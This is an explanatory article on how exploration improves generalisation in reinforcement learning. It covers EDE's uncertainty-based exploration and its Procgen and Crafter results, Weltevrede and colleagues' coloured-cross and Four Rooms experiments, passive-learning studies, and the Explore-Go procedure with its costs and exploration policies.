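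Whether this counts as generalisation depends on the definition. Witty, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Measuring and Characterizing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, separated three abilities. Repetition is good performance in the states that the agent meets when it follows its own policy, interpolation is good performance in other reachable states, and extrapolation is good performance in unreachable ones. Performance is good if the agent's value estimates are within a small margin of the return it actually gets, and that return is within a small margin of the optimum.

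A tabular agent that has explored every reachable state can pass Witty and colleagues' tests for repetition and interpolation. They remark that most observers would still not say that it generalises, because it cannot apply what it learned in one state to another. It fails only their test for extrapolation. They found that deep Q-networks could also fail this test badly. In Amidar, an Atari game in which the player fills in line segments while avoiding enemies, they started a trained agent with one segment already filled in. Its reward dropped by about a factor of ten, even though it started slightly closer to finishing the level.

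Jiang and colleagues use a broader definition, under which the algorithm with the higher test return after the same number of training interactions generalises better. The UCB agent generalises better than the epsilon-greedy one by that standard. Under either definition, the grid experiment provides no evidence about unreachable contexts, because a lookup table holds no information about states that the agent has never visited. Any benefit in those contexts must come from the way a neural network treats similar states.

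### More varied data in Four Rooms

In 2023, Weltevrede and colleagues tested a neural network in both reachable and unreachable contexts. They expected more varied training data to help directly in reachable contexts, and to help indirectly in similar but unreachable ones by giving the network more general internal features.

DQN agents trained for 500,000 steps in a small Four Rooms grid, with rooms of 3 by 3 cells and 40 training contexts. The agents differed only in how long they explored, with ε falling linearly from 1 to 0.01 over the first 50,000, 100,000, 200,000, 300,000 or all 500,000 steps. The replay buffer held every transition, so exploratory data from early in training stayed in it throughout.

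Weltevrede and colleagues used two test sets of 40 contexts each. For the reachable set, they took the training contexts and changed only the agent's position and direction. For the unreachable set, they also replaced each arrangement of doorways with one absent from training. They kept the goal's location, so this test was milder than the later Explore-Go test, in which the goal's location was also resampled.

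Across 100 runs per setting, agents that explored for longer acted optimally in a larger share of the reachable states. They also did better in the reachable test contexts, as the corollary suggests, and in the unreachable ones, which the corollary does not cover. Training return hardly differed between the agents, so doing better on the training task can't explain the improvement.

The training data had to stay varied throughout training. When Weltevrede and colleagues trained the most exploratory agent for another 500,000 steps with little exploration, its test performance began to fall. The buffer still held the old exploratory transitions, but they made up a shrinking share of each random batch. The researchers then sampled each distinct state-action pair in the buffer with equal probability, however often the agent had experienced it. With this change, test performance kept improving,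 and the agent finished ahead of the ordinary one on every measure except training return.

The researchers also tested which part of the network held the benefit. They took the trained networks of the least and most exploratory agents and froze the convolutional layers, which process the image, along with the fully connected layer after them. They then replaced the remaining layers with a single new layer and trained it almost entirely on data from near-optimal play, with no deliberate exploration. Both networks quickly regained their former training and test performance, and the one from the more exploratory agent kept its advantage in both test sets. Freezing only the convolutional layers did not have this effect.

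The advantage therefore seems to come from the features the network learned, rather than from the final step from features to Q-values. This qualifies the argument of Jiang and colleagues that exploration helps for reasons beyond representation learning. Any benefit in a lookup table must have another source, because a table has no representation to learn, but in Four Rooms most of the benefit appears to come from the representation. Four Rooms is very small, though, and Weltevrede and colleagues left open whether the result would hold in larger environments.

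### Exploring where the agent is uncertain

The UCB agent in the 5-by-5 grid counts its visits, but counting doesn't help when the agent sees colour images that almost never repeat exactly. For such environments, Jiang and colleagues developed Exploration via Distributional Ensemble (EDE), which is based on a form of deep Q-learning and replaces the count with an estimate of how much the agent still has to learn about each action.

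Exploring reduces epistemic uncertainty, which comes from a lack of data. It is hard to separate this from aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from randomness in the outcome and remains however much data the agent collects. Training on many levels creates a lot of aleatoric uncertainty, because the agent isn't told which level it is in, and states that look the same can lead to different returns in different levels. An agent that seeks out both kinds of uncertainty may keep returning to situations where it has nothing left to learn.

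EDE builds on Quantile Regression DQN (QR-DQN), which estimates quantiles to predict a distribution of possible returns for each action instead of a single average. The 90% quantile, for example, is the level that the return stays below 90% of the time. To learn it, training penalises an estimate nine times as heavily for being too low as for being too high, so the estimate settles at that level. EDE uses 200 quantiles per action.

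It then adds an ensemble of five output modules, called heads, that each predict all the quantiles from the same features. The heads start with different random weights and train on different batches from the replay buffer. Their predictions should converge where there is plenty of data, but they differ where there is little because they reflect the heads' different starting weights and batches.

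Let θᵢⱼ be head i's estimate of quantile j for a given state and action, with m heads and n quantiles. Let θ̄ⱼ be the average of quantile j over the heads, and let Q be the average of all the θ̄ⱼ, which serves as the ordinary Q-value. The two uncertainties are then

epistemic: σ²_epi = (1 / nm) Σⱼ Σᵢ (θᵢⱼ − θ̄ⱼ)²

aleatoric: σ²_ale = (1 / n) Σⱼ (θ̄ⱼ − Q)²

The epistemic part measures how much the heads disagree about the same quantile. The aleatoric part measures the spread of returns in the heads' average prediction. The following made-up example has two heads and two quantiles.

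| | Head 1 | Head 2 | Q | σ²_epi | σ²_ale |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Action A | 0 and 10 | 0 and 10 | 5 | 0 | 25 |
| Action B | 3 and 3 | 7 and 7 | 5 | 4 | 0 |

Both heads agree that action A is a gamble, so trying it again would teach the agent little. They disagree about action B, so trying it would be informative. EDE takes the action with the highest value of

Q(s, a) + φ σ_epi(s, a)

where φ sets the weight of exploration. With φ = 1, action A scores 5 and action B scores 5 + 2 = 7, so the agent tries B. If the bonus were based on the total variance, A would score 10 and B would still score 7, and the agent would take the gamble again.

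The uncertainty bonus has a weakness late in training. Once the agent has a good policy, it may visit some parts of the environment so rarely that the network forgets them. EDE therefore adds temporally equalised exploration (TEE). Many copies of the agent, called workers, play in parallel and add their transitions to one shared buffer. Each worker uses the same network but a different exploration weight. With K workers numbered k = 0, 1, …, K − 1, the weight of worker k is

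φ λ^(1 + αk / (K − 1))

In the Procgen experiments, Jiang and colleagues used 64 workers with φ = 30, λ = 0.6 and α = 7. The weights therefore range from 18 for the worker that explores most to about 0.5 for the one that explores least, and about half are below 3. Some workers mostly exploit what the agent has learned while others keep exploring until the end, so the buffer keeps receiving data from different ways of playing. This only works with an off-policy learner because several policies produce the data.

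### Results on Procgen

Jiang and colleagues tested EDE in Procgen's standard easy setting, with five runs per game. After the usual rescaling of scores, EDE's median was almost three times QR-DQN's, and its interquartile mean (the average after discarding the top and bottom quarters of the scores) was more than twice QR-DQN's. EDE's mean was about the same as that of IDAAC, a PPO-based method that was then among the best on Procgen.

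These averages hide large differences between games. The table shows the test scores of EDE, PPO and IDAAC in six games, next to the scores for random play that Keshari measured in 2026.

| Game | Random play | PPO | IDAAC | EDE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BigFish | 0.84 | 3.7 | 18.5 | 22.1 |
| Dodgeball | 0.47 | 1.6 | 3.2 | 13.3 |
| StarPilot | 1.67 | 24.9 | 37.0 | 49.6 |
| CoinRun | 3.28 | 8.6 | 9.4 | 6.7 |
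| Heist | 3.15 | 2.5 | 3.5 | 1.5 |
| Miner | 1.17 | 8.4 | 9.5 | 0.7 |

Jiang and colleagues list final scores for eight methods across all 16 games, taking most of the other methods' results from earlier work. EDE has the highest test score in four games and the lowest in eight, and IDAAC beats it in 11. The comparison somewhat favours IDAAC, whose settings were tuned for each game, whereas Jiang and colleagues tuned EDE only on BigFish.

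In heist and miner, EDE scores below random play. Keshari's protocol differs from that of Jiang and colleagues, so small differences in score mean little, but EDE clearly did not learn to play new levels of these games. In heist, it scored 7.2 on the training levels, so it learned those levels, but nothing it learned carried over to new ones. In miner, it scored only 1.1 on the training levels, so it hardly learned the game. Jiang and colleagues note that value-based methods generally do poorly in these two games and in chaser and maze, and suggest that the games require planning too far ahead.

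In the games where EDE did best on new levels, it also did better on the training levels. In Dodgeball, it scored 15.9 in training against IDAAC's 4.9, and in BigFish 27.5 against 21.8. Some or all of its advantage on new levels may therefore come from learning the training levels faster. Jiang and colleagues accept this possibility and point out that both explanations could be true. They also found that, across seven earlier methods, higher training scores went with higher test scores in many of the games. The Procgen results therefore show that better exploration can raise test scores, but they don't isolate the benefit of exploring after the agent has mastered its training levels. The diverse-replay study is better evidence for that benefit, because training returns barely differed.

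### Which parts of EDE matter

Jiang and colleagues tested parts of EDE separately. Adding only the epistemic bonus to QR-DQN helped more than adding only TEE, which in that version gave each worker a different, constant ε. Full EDE did better than either.

Including aleatoric uncertainty in the bonus significantly lowered scores on both training and test levels. Two established exploration methods that don't separate epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty, Bootstrapped DQN and a version of UCB for ordinary DQN, did worse on Procgen than DQN with epsilon-greedy, although both are competitive on Atari. A method that repeats each random action for several steps improved QR-DQN only slightly. NoisyNet, which adds learnable noise to the network's weights, did best among the alternatives but still worse than EDE.

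Jiang and colleagues also investigated why value-based methods had lagged behind PPO on Procgen. DQN and PPO performed about equally well when trained on a single level of each of ten games, so DQN has no general difficulty learning these games. Giving the network the identity of the current level did not improve its training performance. Predicting distributions of returns helped somewhat, but better exploration accounted for most of EDE's improvement.

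### Crafter

The other benchmark was Crafter, a survival game that generates a new world for every episode. Its score combines many abilities into a percentage. The results below are averages over ten runs after one million steps.

| Method | Crafter score |
|---|---|
| Rainbow (an improved DQN) | 4.3% |
| PPO | 4.6% |
| DreamerV2 (a world-model agent) | 10.0% |
| EDE | 11.7% |
| LSTM-SPCNN (a specialised, much larger network) | 12.1% |

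Jiang and colleagues built EDE on the Rainbow code and attribute most of the difference between EDE and Rainbow to exploration. But they also changed the type of value distribution, doubled the batch size and removed a scheme for prioritising transitions in the buffer, and these changes may have contributed to the difference.

The Crafter experiment had only one worker, so it could not use TEE. It replaced the upper-confidence rule with Thompson sampling, in which the agent draws a random score for each action from a normal distribution with mean Q and standard deviation φσ_epi, then takes the action with the highest score. The result therefore supports the uncertainty estimate but not TEE. It also provides little evidence about performance with a fixed set of training contexts, because Crafter has a practically unlimited supply of new worlds and no separate test set. Scores in Crafter instead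 reflect how efficiently the agent learns across many worlds.

One version of the paper describes EDE's results on Procgen and Crafter as state-of-the-art. In the abstract published by NeurIPS, Jiang and colleagues claim only "strong performance", which fits the scores for individual games better.

### Costs and later work

With five heads, each EDE training step takes about 2.5 times as long as in QR-DQN. With three heads, it takes about 1.7 times as long, and performance fell little in a small test. Jiang and colleagues developed EDE only for value-based methods. They expected that similar ideas could help policy-optimisation methods such as PPO, but did not test this. TEE in its present form cannot work with on-policy data.

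Later work has partly filled that gap. Weltevrede and colleagues mention VSOP, a 2024 on-policy method by Jesson and colleagues that improved generalisation on Procgen using Thompson sampling among other changes. Its successor, VSOP-3D, achieved further gains on Procgen, which Keshari attributes to a larger architecture combined with a change to the algorithm. Exploration is therefore one of several ways to raise Procgen scores, and comparing complete methods doesn't show how much of a gain comes from exploration.

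In their Explore-Go paper, Weltevrede and colleagues call EDE the best method they know of that uses exploration specifically to improve generalisation. They tested TEE separately, with count-based bonuses in Four Rooms, where it explored more of the environment than Explore-Go but generalised worse. TEE's value estimates were also less accurate, which suggests that visiting more states helps less when the agent learns the wrong values for them.

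## How could visiting more training states help in states that training can never reach?

In Four Rooms, agents that explored their training layouts more widely also did better in layouts they could not have reached during training. Better practice in reachable states does not directly explain this, because the test episodes contain none of those states. Weltevrede and colleagues suggest that the extra states change what the neural network learns to ignore, much as data augmentation does in image recognition. Their explanation treats every context as a starting state, a simplification that may not always hold.

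### Contexts as starting states

Weltevrede, Spaan and colleagues (2024), in *Exploration Implies Data Augmentation*, simply assumed that the context affects nothing but the starting state. The 2026 version of the paper derives this from a weaker assumption, that the agent's observations are Markovian. Let a state s = (s′, c) consist of an underlying state s′ and a context c, and write o(s) for what the agent observes. The observations are Markovian if they contain everything that determines rewards and transitions:

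R(s, a) = R(o(s), a) and T(s, a) = T(o(s), a), for every state s and action a

Two states that look the same then also behave the same. One can therefore build a new MDP whose states are the observations, ŝ = o(s), with these rewards and transitions:

R̂(ŝ, a) = R(o(s), a) and T̂(ŝ, a) = T(o(s), a)

The context has dropped out of both functions and remains only in the distribution of starting states. For discrete states and contexts, this is

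p̂(ŝ₀) = Σ_c p(c) Σ_s′ p(s′ | c) × 1[o(s′, c) = ŝ₀]

The last factor is 1 if the first observation is ŝ₀ and 0 otherwise, so the sum is the probability that a random context and starting position produce ŝ₀. With n training contexts, each has probability 1/n, and together they cover only some of the possible starting states. An optimal policy for the new MDP is also optimal for the original family of problems.

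In Four Rooms, the image does not show where the agent started, but the observation is still Markovian because the starting cell does not affect what happens after the agent has moved. Two contexts with the same doorways and goal therefore share their states, so what the agent learns in a cell in one context also holds in the other.

Any state can also serve as the start of some context. An agent that reaches an unfamiliar state has therefore found a new, reachable context, without anyone designing another layout.

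The derivation fails when the observation hides something relevant, as in Biedenkapp's example of an invisible binary context. An agent with a first-person view, for instance, has to use its history of observations and actions instead of the state. Weltevrede and colleagues expect wider coverage of histories to help in the same way, but they do not formalise this.

### The coloured cross

Weltevrede and colleagues built a cross-shaped grid world to show how reachable states could matter for unreachable ones. The grid is 5 by 5 cells, with the goal in the centre and four arms of two cells each. The agent can move up, down, left or right. Reaching the goal gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode, and the agent has 20 steps to get there. Extra transitions connect the ends of neighbouring arms. For example, moving right from the end of the top arm takes the agent to the end of the right arm.

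Each of the four training contexts has its own background colour (blue, green, red or magenta) and its own starting arm. On the blue background, the agent starts at the end of the top arm, so the best action is always down. Each of the other colours also has a single best direction.

An agent that follows the optimal paths visits two cells in each context before it reaches the goal. In these eight states, the background colour determines the correct action. If the agent also uses the extra transitions to visit all eight cells on each background, it covers the 4 × 8 = 32 reachable states. Each of the four actions is then correct in exactly two cells on every background, so the colour doesn't help predict the correct action.

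| Rule the network could learn | Correct in the 8 states on optimal paths | Correct in all 32 reachable states |
|---|---|---|
| Choose the action by background colour | 8 | 8 |
| Choose the action by position | 8 | 32 |

If an agent trains only on the optimal paths, both rules fit its data perfectly, and nothing in the data favours the one that would work on a new background. If it trains on all reachable states, the colour rule is wrong in three quarters of them, so training will correct it.

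Weltevrede and colleagues trained PPO agents on the four contexts for 50,000 steps and tested them from the same starting cells on a white background. No action changes the background, so the white contexts are unreachable. Across 100 runs, ordinary PPO became almost optimal in training but could not consistently solve the white version. Other PPO agents used Explore-Go, which here took up to eight random actions at the start of each training episode. They learned more slowly and ended with similar training returns, but did significantly better on the white background.

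Weltevrede and colleagues tentatively attribute the difference to the more varied states. PPO did not always fail, which fits the table, since an agent that trains on the eight states could learn either rule. An ordinary PPO agent also moves around enough early in training to see some of the other cells.

### Exploration as data augmentation

Data augmentation adds altered copies of examples to a training set. For instance, engineers training an image classifier may crop or recolour a photograph of a dog and keep the label "dog", so that the network learns to ignore framing and colour. They have to know in advance that such alterations don't change the right answer.

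In the cross, exploration produces similar copies without that knowledge. The top arm on a red background is a recoloured version of the top arm on a blue one, and the best action in both is down. The agent reaches the red version by walking there and learns the right action from the reward. Weltevrede and colleagues call this implicit data augmentation. They use "data augmentation" broadly, for anything that artificially enlarges the training data to improve generalisation.

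*Explore-Go* states the idea more formally by grouping states that have the same optimal action. The cross has four such groups, each with eight states (two cells on four backgrounds). The more states in a group the agent trains on, the more likely the network is to ignore the differences between them. If it ignores colour altogether, it will also act correctly on a white background.

Extra states in Four Rooms could work in a similar way to recolourings, though less neatly. Suppose that in one training layout, the agent's usual route ends with a left turn after a doorway near the bottom of the grid. The network could learn to associate that doorway's location with turning left. From other cells in the same layout, the doorway is in the same place, but the best action may be to turn right or go straight. An agent that practises from those cells has to learn how its position relates to the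 doorway and the goal, which it also needs to know in a new layout.

Work on image recognition makes this extension more plausible. Weltevrede and colleagues cite studies in which augmentation improved generalisation even when it produced unrealistic images, such as through random filters or mixed features, or when researchers applied it to only some classes. The added examples therefore need not closely resemble the test cases. But these results come from deliberately altered images, so they only suggest that states found by exploration will have the same effect.

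### What exploration cannot separate

*Explore-Go* acknowledges that visiting every reachable training state does not guarantee good performance on white. A network could in principle learn a separate rule for each colour. The argument relies on networks tending to find one rule for every colour when such a rule fits the data.

Exploration also removes only correlations that some reachable states violate. This is why the cross needs its extra transitions. Without them, the agent could move from one arm to another only through the centre, where the episode ends. Each background would then have just two reachable cells, and its colour would perfectly predict the action however much the agent explored.

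The training contexts must also vary. If the agent trained only on the blue background, it could visit all eight cells but would never see another colour, so the network could not learn from its data to treat white like blue. Exploration combines variations that the training contexts already contain, so here it can show the agent every position against each of the four colours but cannot add a fifth colour.

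Some correlations remain even when training covers the full cross. The goal is in the centre in all four contexts, and the agent cannot move it, so "go to the green square" and "go to the middle of the image" give the same action in all 32 states. An agent that learned the second rule would pass the white test but fail if someone moved the goal. CoinRun has the same problem on a larger scale, since exploration could not distinguish going to the coin from going right.

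### Shared representations

Jiang and colleagues offer a different explanation, emphasising that exploration teaches an agent to recover from situations it would otherwise rarely meet. They compare this to DAgger, a method of learning from demonstrations that trains on the learner's own mistakes. In Weltevrede and colleagues' summary, the argument extends to unreachable states because a network can represent two states similarly even when the agent can't get from one to the other. A test state that the agent can't reach in training is then, in effect, reachable in the network's internal representations, so what the agent learned in the similar training state carries over.

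In this account, exploration adds knowledge about states that the network already treats as similar. Weltevrede and colleagues argue that it also changes which states the network treats as similar. The cross distinguishes these two effects fairly well. If the network already represented each cell the same way on every background, the eight states on the optimal paths would be enough to learn the right action for each cell, and exploration would add little. Ordinary PPO often failed on the white background, so exploration probably improved the representation itself.

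Jiang and colleagues' account fits the bigfish example better, because the agent needs to have practised a particular detour, which it would not learn from a good representation alone. The two explanations are compatible, and Weltevrede and colleagues attribute the benefit only partly to representation learning. But the diverse-replay study suggests that the representation mattered most in Four Rooms.

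### When the extra states come with wrong targets

In image recognition, an augmented image keeps its correct label, but an exploring agent has to estimate its own labels, and those estimates are often poor in states it rarely visits.

Suppose a DQN agent learns the cross with the discount factor of the PPO experiment, γ = 0.9. The value of an arm's inner cell is 1, because the next move earns the reward, and the value of its end cell is 0.9. The agent then explores on the blue background by moving right from the end of the top arm to the end of the right arm. It receives no reward, so the correct target for this move is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, slightly less than the 0.9 for going straight down.

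However, DQN computes the target from the highest Q-value that the network estimates at the end of the right arm. That estimate is a guess if the agent has never moved left from there on a blue background.

| Highest estimated Q-value at the end of the right arm | Target for moving right from the top | Preferred move from the top, if the estimate for down is correct |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 (correct) | 0.81 | Down |
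| 0.5 (too low) | 0.45 | Down |
| 1.1 (too high) | 0.99 | Right |

The middle row shows that a wrong value does not always lead to a wrong action. But when the estimate is too high, the agent prefers the detour, and the error spreads to the values of states that bootstrap from this one. Trying the best action once does not fully solve the problem, because that action's target depends on the estimate for the next state, which may be just as inaccurate. If the agent follows its own policy from the new state to the end of the episode, it eventually reaches a real reward, which can correct the estimates along the way. An exploring agent often changes direction before it reaches that reward.

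Wrong targets can also undo the benefit of augmentation. The true value of a cell is the same on all four backgrounds, so a network that ignores colour can fit the correct targets exactly. If the target for one cell is 0.9 on red but 0.5 on blue, the network can fit both only by using colour again. It then learns a new spurious correlation between the value and a combination of colour and position. Training on the extra states may still be worthwhile, because some incorrect actions in the 32 states would break the original link between colour and action. Which effect is stronger depends on the environment.

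Weltevrede and colleagues looked for both effects in Four Rooms by adding a small fraction of random transitions to the replay buffer of a DQN agent. Because the grid is small, they could compute the optimal value of every state in the 200 training layouts and compare it with the network's estimate. Over 20 runs of eight million steps, the random transitions barely changed the training return, slightly raised the return in unreachable layouts, and increased the average error of the value estimates.

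The experiment shows that extra states can improve generalisation while making values less accurate. It does not show that the inaccuracy hurt the agent's performance, since the test return rose. Testing that would require keeping the added transitions the same and changing only their targets, for example by training one agent on the exact optimal values. Weltevrede and colleagues concede that their results "do not fully isolate or prove" the trade-off between coverage and value error. In a separate test, training on the data from Explore-Go's exploration phase raised the value error and lowered the test return, which fits their argument better, though the composition of the buffer also changed.

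### Learning from someone else's experience

Other research supports part of this argument but challenges the emphasis on targets. In a 1963 psychology experiment, Held and Hein linked pairs of kittens so that both saw the same scenes but only one controlled the movement. Only the active kitten developed normal visual abilities. In *The Difficulty of Passive Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Ostrovski, Castro and Dabney (2021) set up a similar test with two DQN agents. The active agent played an Atari game and learned from the resulting data. The passive agent never played during training but learned from the same batches of data in the same order. The networks differed only in their random starting weights.

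Across 57 Atari games, the passive agent generally did much worse than the active one, which Ostrovski and colleagues call the tandem effect. After 100 million steps, the two agents preferred different actions in more than 75% of states on average. Their value estimates were similar for the actions the active agent preferred, but less so for other actions, because the data contained less information about them. In about 12 games, the passive network greatly overestimated some values, and the errors grew during training.

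An active agent can correct such mistakes. If it overestimates an action, it tries the action, gets a worse result than predicted and lowers its estimate. A passive agent may keep the same overestimate indefinitely, because the other agent has no reason to try that action.

Ostrovski and colleagues conclude that bootstrapping amplifies the passive agent's failure but doesn't cause it. They gave the passive agent the active agent's targets, so both networks trained on the same inputs and targets. The active agent learned the game from this data. The passive agent no longer overestimated values relative to the active one, yet it still failed in all but the easiest games. The effect also appeared in a supervised version of the task without bootstrapping. Ostrovski and colleagues attribute the failure more to the network's tendency to extrapolate wrongly about actions that are rare in the data.

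The inaccurate-target argument may therefore be incomplete. Better targets for exploratory transitions would correct the values of actions in the buffer, but the network could still be wrong about neighbouring actions that the buffer barely contains. The agent may also need to try the actions that its network currently overrates.

The same study offers some support for exploration. The more random actions the active agent took, the closer the passive agent came to its performance. Making the game less predictable by sometimes repeating the previous action had little effect, presumably because it added no new actions to the data. A larger buffer mostly delayed the passive agent's decline.

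In a further test, the passive agent started as an exact copy of a trained agent and then learned only from data that the frozen original generated. The copy's performance fell rapidly in all but the easiest games. Even data from a good policy was too narrow to preserve the copy's policy.

### The curse of diversity

The tandem experiment is an extreme case, because an exploring DQN agent still collects its own data. *The Curse of Diversity in Ensemble-Based Exploration* (Lin, D'Oro et al., 2024) studies a milder version. Ensemble-based exploration trains several agents at once, in the hope that their different policies will explore more of the environment. The agents take turns playing whole episodes, and all their experience goes into one buffer. With ten agents, however, each produces only about a tenth of the data it learns from.

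Lin and colleagues compared the individual members of such ensembles with single agents that had as much data and the same network capacity. The members did worse in most of 55 Atari games and in three of four simulated robot tasks, where a deliberately small buffer made the effect clearer. Letting the members vote on each action, or averaging their actions, often made up for the loss. In most of the Atari games where the voting ensemble beat a single agent, its individual members did not, so the advantage came mainly from voting rather than exploration.

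Varied data usually also comes from other policies, so Lin and colleagues ran a test to separate the two effects. Two agents shared a buffer and trained on the same batches, but the first played 90% of the episodes and the second played 10%. The second agent did significantly worse than the first, by about as much as an ensemble member does compared with a single agent. Both agents had the same coverage, so the gap must come from how little of the data the second agent produced itself.

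The result also provides indirect evidence that coverage helps. Like the agent that played 10% of the episodes, each ensemble member produces 10% of its own training data. The rest comes from nine other policies instead of one, which should make learning harder, yet the ensemble members performed better. Lin and colleagues infer that the wider coverage was probably highly beneficial, but leave a rigorous test to future work.

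Larger buffers reduced the problem in two of the robot tasks but did not help consistently, and the gap largely remained in the Atari games Lin and colleagues examined. Smaller ensembles and more shared network layers helped individual members, but also made them more alike and reduced the benefit of voting. Training each member to predict the others' values as an extra task, which was meant to give it better internal features, worked better. This fits the view that representations matter, although Lin and colleagues tested agents in the games they were trained on, not in new contexts.

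The curse of diversity may also have contributed to the poor Procgen results of Bootstrapped DQN, the method that Lin and colleagues used for Atari. Jiang and colleagues explained those results in terms of the two kinds of uncertainty, but their experiment cannot separate the two explanations.

### Passive learning with a world model

*Offline vs. Online Learning in Model-based RL* (Chen, Shi and colleagues, 2025) found that passive agents generally did worse than the active agent whose data they learned from, even when they used a world model. A world model learns how the environment works, which doesn't depend on who collected the data, and it lets an agent practise its own policy in imagined episodes. The paper tested DreamerV3 on 31 tasks, including robot control and simple games. One passive agent received the active agent's data in the original order, as in the tandem experiment, and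 another had access to all the data from the start.

In a simple maze, the cells on the active agent's final route had a median of 650 visits in the training data. The median was 54.5 for the passive agent with access to all the data and 37 for the passive agent that received the data in order, and neither passive agent reached the goal. Chen and colleagues explain that a policy can learn to exploit mistakes in the world model, such as a region where the model wrongly predicts a high reward. An active agent goes to that region and corrects the model, while a passive agent keeps practising in the faulty simulation. In the real maze, the passive agent's policy then leads it into states where the model is even less reliable. In some tasks, the researchers gave the passive agent a world model equivalent to the active agent's throughout training. The passive agent still did worse, to varying degrees,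 so errors in the world model were not the whole cause.

Adding exploratory data to the training set helped, and Chen and colleagues recommend collecting such data alongside expert demonstrations, which were not enough on their own. Letting the passive agent occasionally act for itself also helped. An agent that collected new data when its world model's errors indicated unfamiliar states matched the active agent with additional interaction equal to only 6% of its original dataset.

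None of the three studies of passive learning tested unreachable contexts, so they cannot confirm that inaccurate values harm generalisation there. They do suggest that an agent benefits both from wide coverage and from trying out its own policy in the states it learns about. One way to provide both is to use exploration to set the agent's starting state and then have the agent follow its own policy from there.

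## How does Explore-Go work?

Explore-Go divides each training episode into two phases. First, an exploration policy takes the agent somewhere new. Then the agent tries to solve the task from there, and it learns only from this second phase. Weltevrede and colleagues designed the method to give the agent more states to train on while keeping the targets for those states accurate. It uses existing exploration techniques at a different point in the episode, so they don't present it as a new way of exploring.

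### The procedure

A training episode runs as follows:

1. The environment draws a training context and a starting state, as usual.
2. The program draws a whole number k uniformly between 0 and K, a maximum that the researcher sets in advance.
3. A pure exploration policy, which ignores the task's reward, chooses the first k actions.
4. The agent treats the state it has reached as the start of the episode. An ordinary algorithm such as DQN or PPO takes over, with whatever exploration it normally does, and runs until the episode ends.
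5. The main agent trains on the transitions from step 4 and discards those from step 3.

Suppose the agent normally starts in the top left room of a Four Rooms layout, and the goal is in the bottom right room. If k is 0, the episode starts in the usual place. If k is 30, the exploration policy may leave the agent in a corner of the top right room, and the agent has to find the goal from there. The doorways and the goal haven't moved, and the agent gets to the new starting point by acting, so that point is always reachable and nobody needs to know in advance which states are. Varying k also spreads the new starts more evenly than a fixed number of exploration steps would.

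Some agents have a first-person view and use a recurrent network, which carries a memory from one step to the next. Explore-Go clears this memory when the exploration phase ends, so the agent begins as if the episode had started there. Otherwise, it would learn to act with a memory it won't have at test time. Test episodes have no exploration phase, so the agent has to solve each new context from its given starting state.

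### Why the targets should be more accurate

In the coloured cross, a DQN agent that explored by moving from the top arm to the right arm had to compute its target from a guess about the right arm's value. Explore-Go discards that transition and starts the agent's episode at the end of the right arm. The agent follows its current policy from there, so it can correct its overestimates by acting on them. Once it learns to move left twice, it receives the reward, and its estimates for that arm can converge to the true values.

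Explore-Go therefore avoids much of the problem of passive learning, because the main agent trains on experience from its own policy. The targets are still inexact, because DQN bootstraps from its own estimates, which are poor early in training wherever the agent starts. Weltevrede and colleagues rely on the ordinary algorithm to learn good behaviour from the new starting states over time, as it would from the original ones.

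### Why it works with on-policy algorithms

PPO needs data that its current policy has just collected, so one can't simply add exploratory transitions to its training batch. Explore-Go doesn't have to, because the main policy chooses every action in the second phase. From PPO's point of view, the states, actions, rewards and transitions are the same as before, and only the distribution of starting states is different. If no episode ends during exploration, the new distribution is

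p_new(s) = (1 / (K + 1)) × Σₖ P(sₖ = s), summed over k = 0, 1, …, K

where P(sₖ = s) is the probability that the exploration policy is in state s after k steps from an ordinary training start. The term for k = 0 is the original distribution, so the original starts remain possible. With K = 50, however, only one episode in 51 skips the exploration phase. If the exploration policy is itself still learning, p_new also shifts during training, but each batch still comes from the current main policy.

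Off-policy algorithms need no special treatment either. DQN stores the transitions from the second phase in its replay buffer and trains on them as usual. Explore-Go therefore works with more algorithms than temporally equalised exploration (TEE), which requires an off-policy algorithm.

### What the exploration phase costs

The agent never learns from some of the steps it takes in the environment. Suppose a trained agent needs 20 steps to get from each new start to the goal. With K = 50, an average episode has 25 exploration steps and 20 training steps, so the agent trains on about 44% of its steps. The table repeats this calculation for the three values of K that Weltevrede and colleagues tried in Four Rooms, ignoring time limits and episodes that end early.

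| K | Average exploration steps | Training steps | Share of steps that train the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 12.5 | 20 | 62% |
| 50 | 25 | 20 | 44% |
| 100 | 50 | 20 | 29% |

The share of steps used for training is higher early on, because an agent that can't yet find the goal uses all 100 steps of a Four Rooms episode. With K = 50, about 75 of those are training steps. Exploration therefore takes up a larger share of the steps as the agent improves. A small K produces starting states close to the original ones, while a large K leaves little data to learn from.

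Some episodes end before the exploration phase is over, for example when the exploration policy reaches the goal. In the published pseudo-code, the environment then resets, the program draws a new k, and the main agent gets no data from that episode. This can happen often in a small environment. In the coloured cross, an agent that takes random actions from the end of an arm has a 48% chance of reaching the goal within eight steps. Averaged over k from 0 to 8, about 22% of episodes would end during exploration. In games where a wrong move is fatal, an exploration policy that soon dies would also provide few new starting states.

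Implementations differ in how they count the discarded steps. The general version of the pseudo-code collects data until it has a set number of training transitions, while the PPO version fixes the total number of steps in each round of data collection. In the Procgen experiments in *Explore-Go*, 64 copies of the game ran for 256 steps each, and the two phases shared these 16,384 steps. The main agent therefore trained on less data than ordinary PPO, and the amount varied. *Explore-Go* lists wasted interactions as a limitation when the exploration policy is inefficient.

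### Choosing an exploration policy

Any pure exploration method can fill the first phase. The two Explore-Go papers used random actions and three kinds of novelty bonus.

| Environment | Main algorithm | Exploration policy | K | Episode limit (steps) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured cross | PPO | Random actions | 8 | 20 |
| Simulated robot control | SAC, RAD | Random actions | 200 | 500 |
| Four Rooms | DQN | Count bonus, using the main agent's own estimates | 50 | 100 |
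| Four Rooms | PPO | Count bonus, with a separate agent | 50 | 100 |
| ViZDoom, a first-person maze | APPO | E3B bonus, with a separate agent | 200 | 525 |
| Procgen | PPO | RND bonus, with a separate agent | 200 | Varies by game |

RAD is a version of SAC that trains on randomly cropped images, and APPO is a version of PPO that collects data and learns at the same time.

Random actions require no training and are enough in the small cross. Weltevrede and colleagues judged them sufficient for the robot tasks too. In larger environments, a randomly moving agent tends to stay near its starting point, so the researchers trained the exploration policy to seek novelty.

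In Four Rooms, the bonus for taking action a in state s is

η(s, a) = 1/√N_g(s, a) × 1[N_e(s, a) = 1]

where N_g is the global count for this action in this state and N_e is the count in the current episode. The last factor is 1 the first time in an episode and 0 afterwards. The global count directs the agent towards actions it has neglected over the whole of training, while the episodic factor stops it from collecting the same bonus repeatedly by going back and forth.

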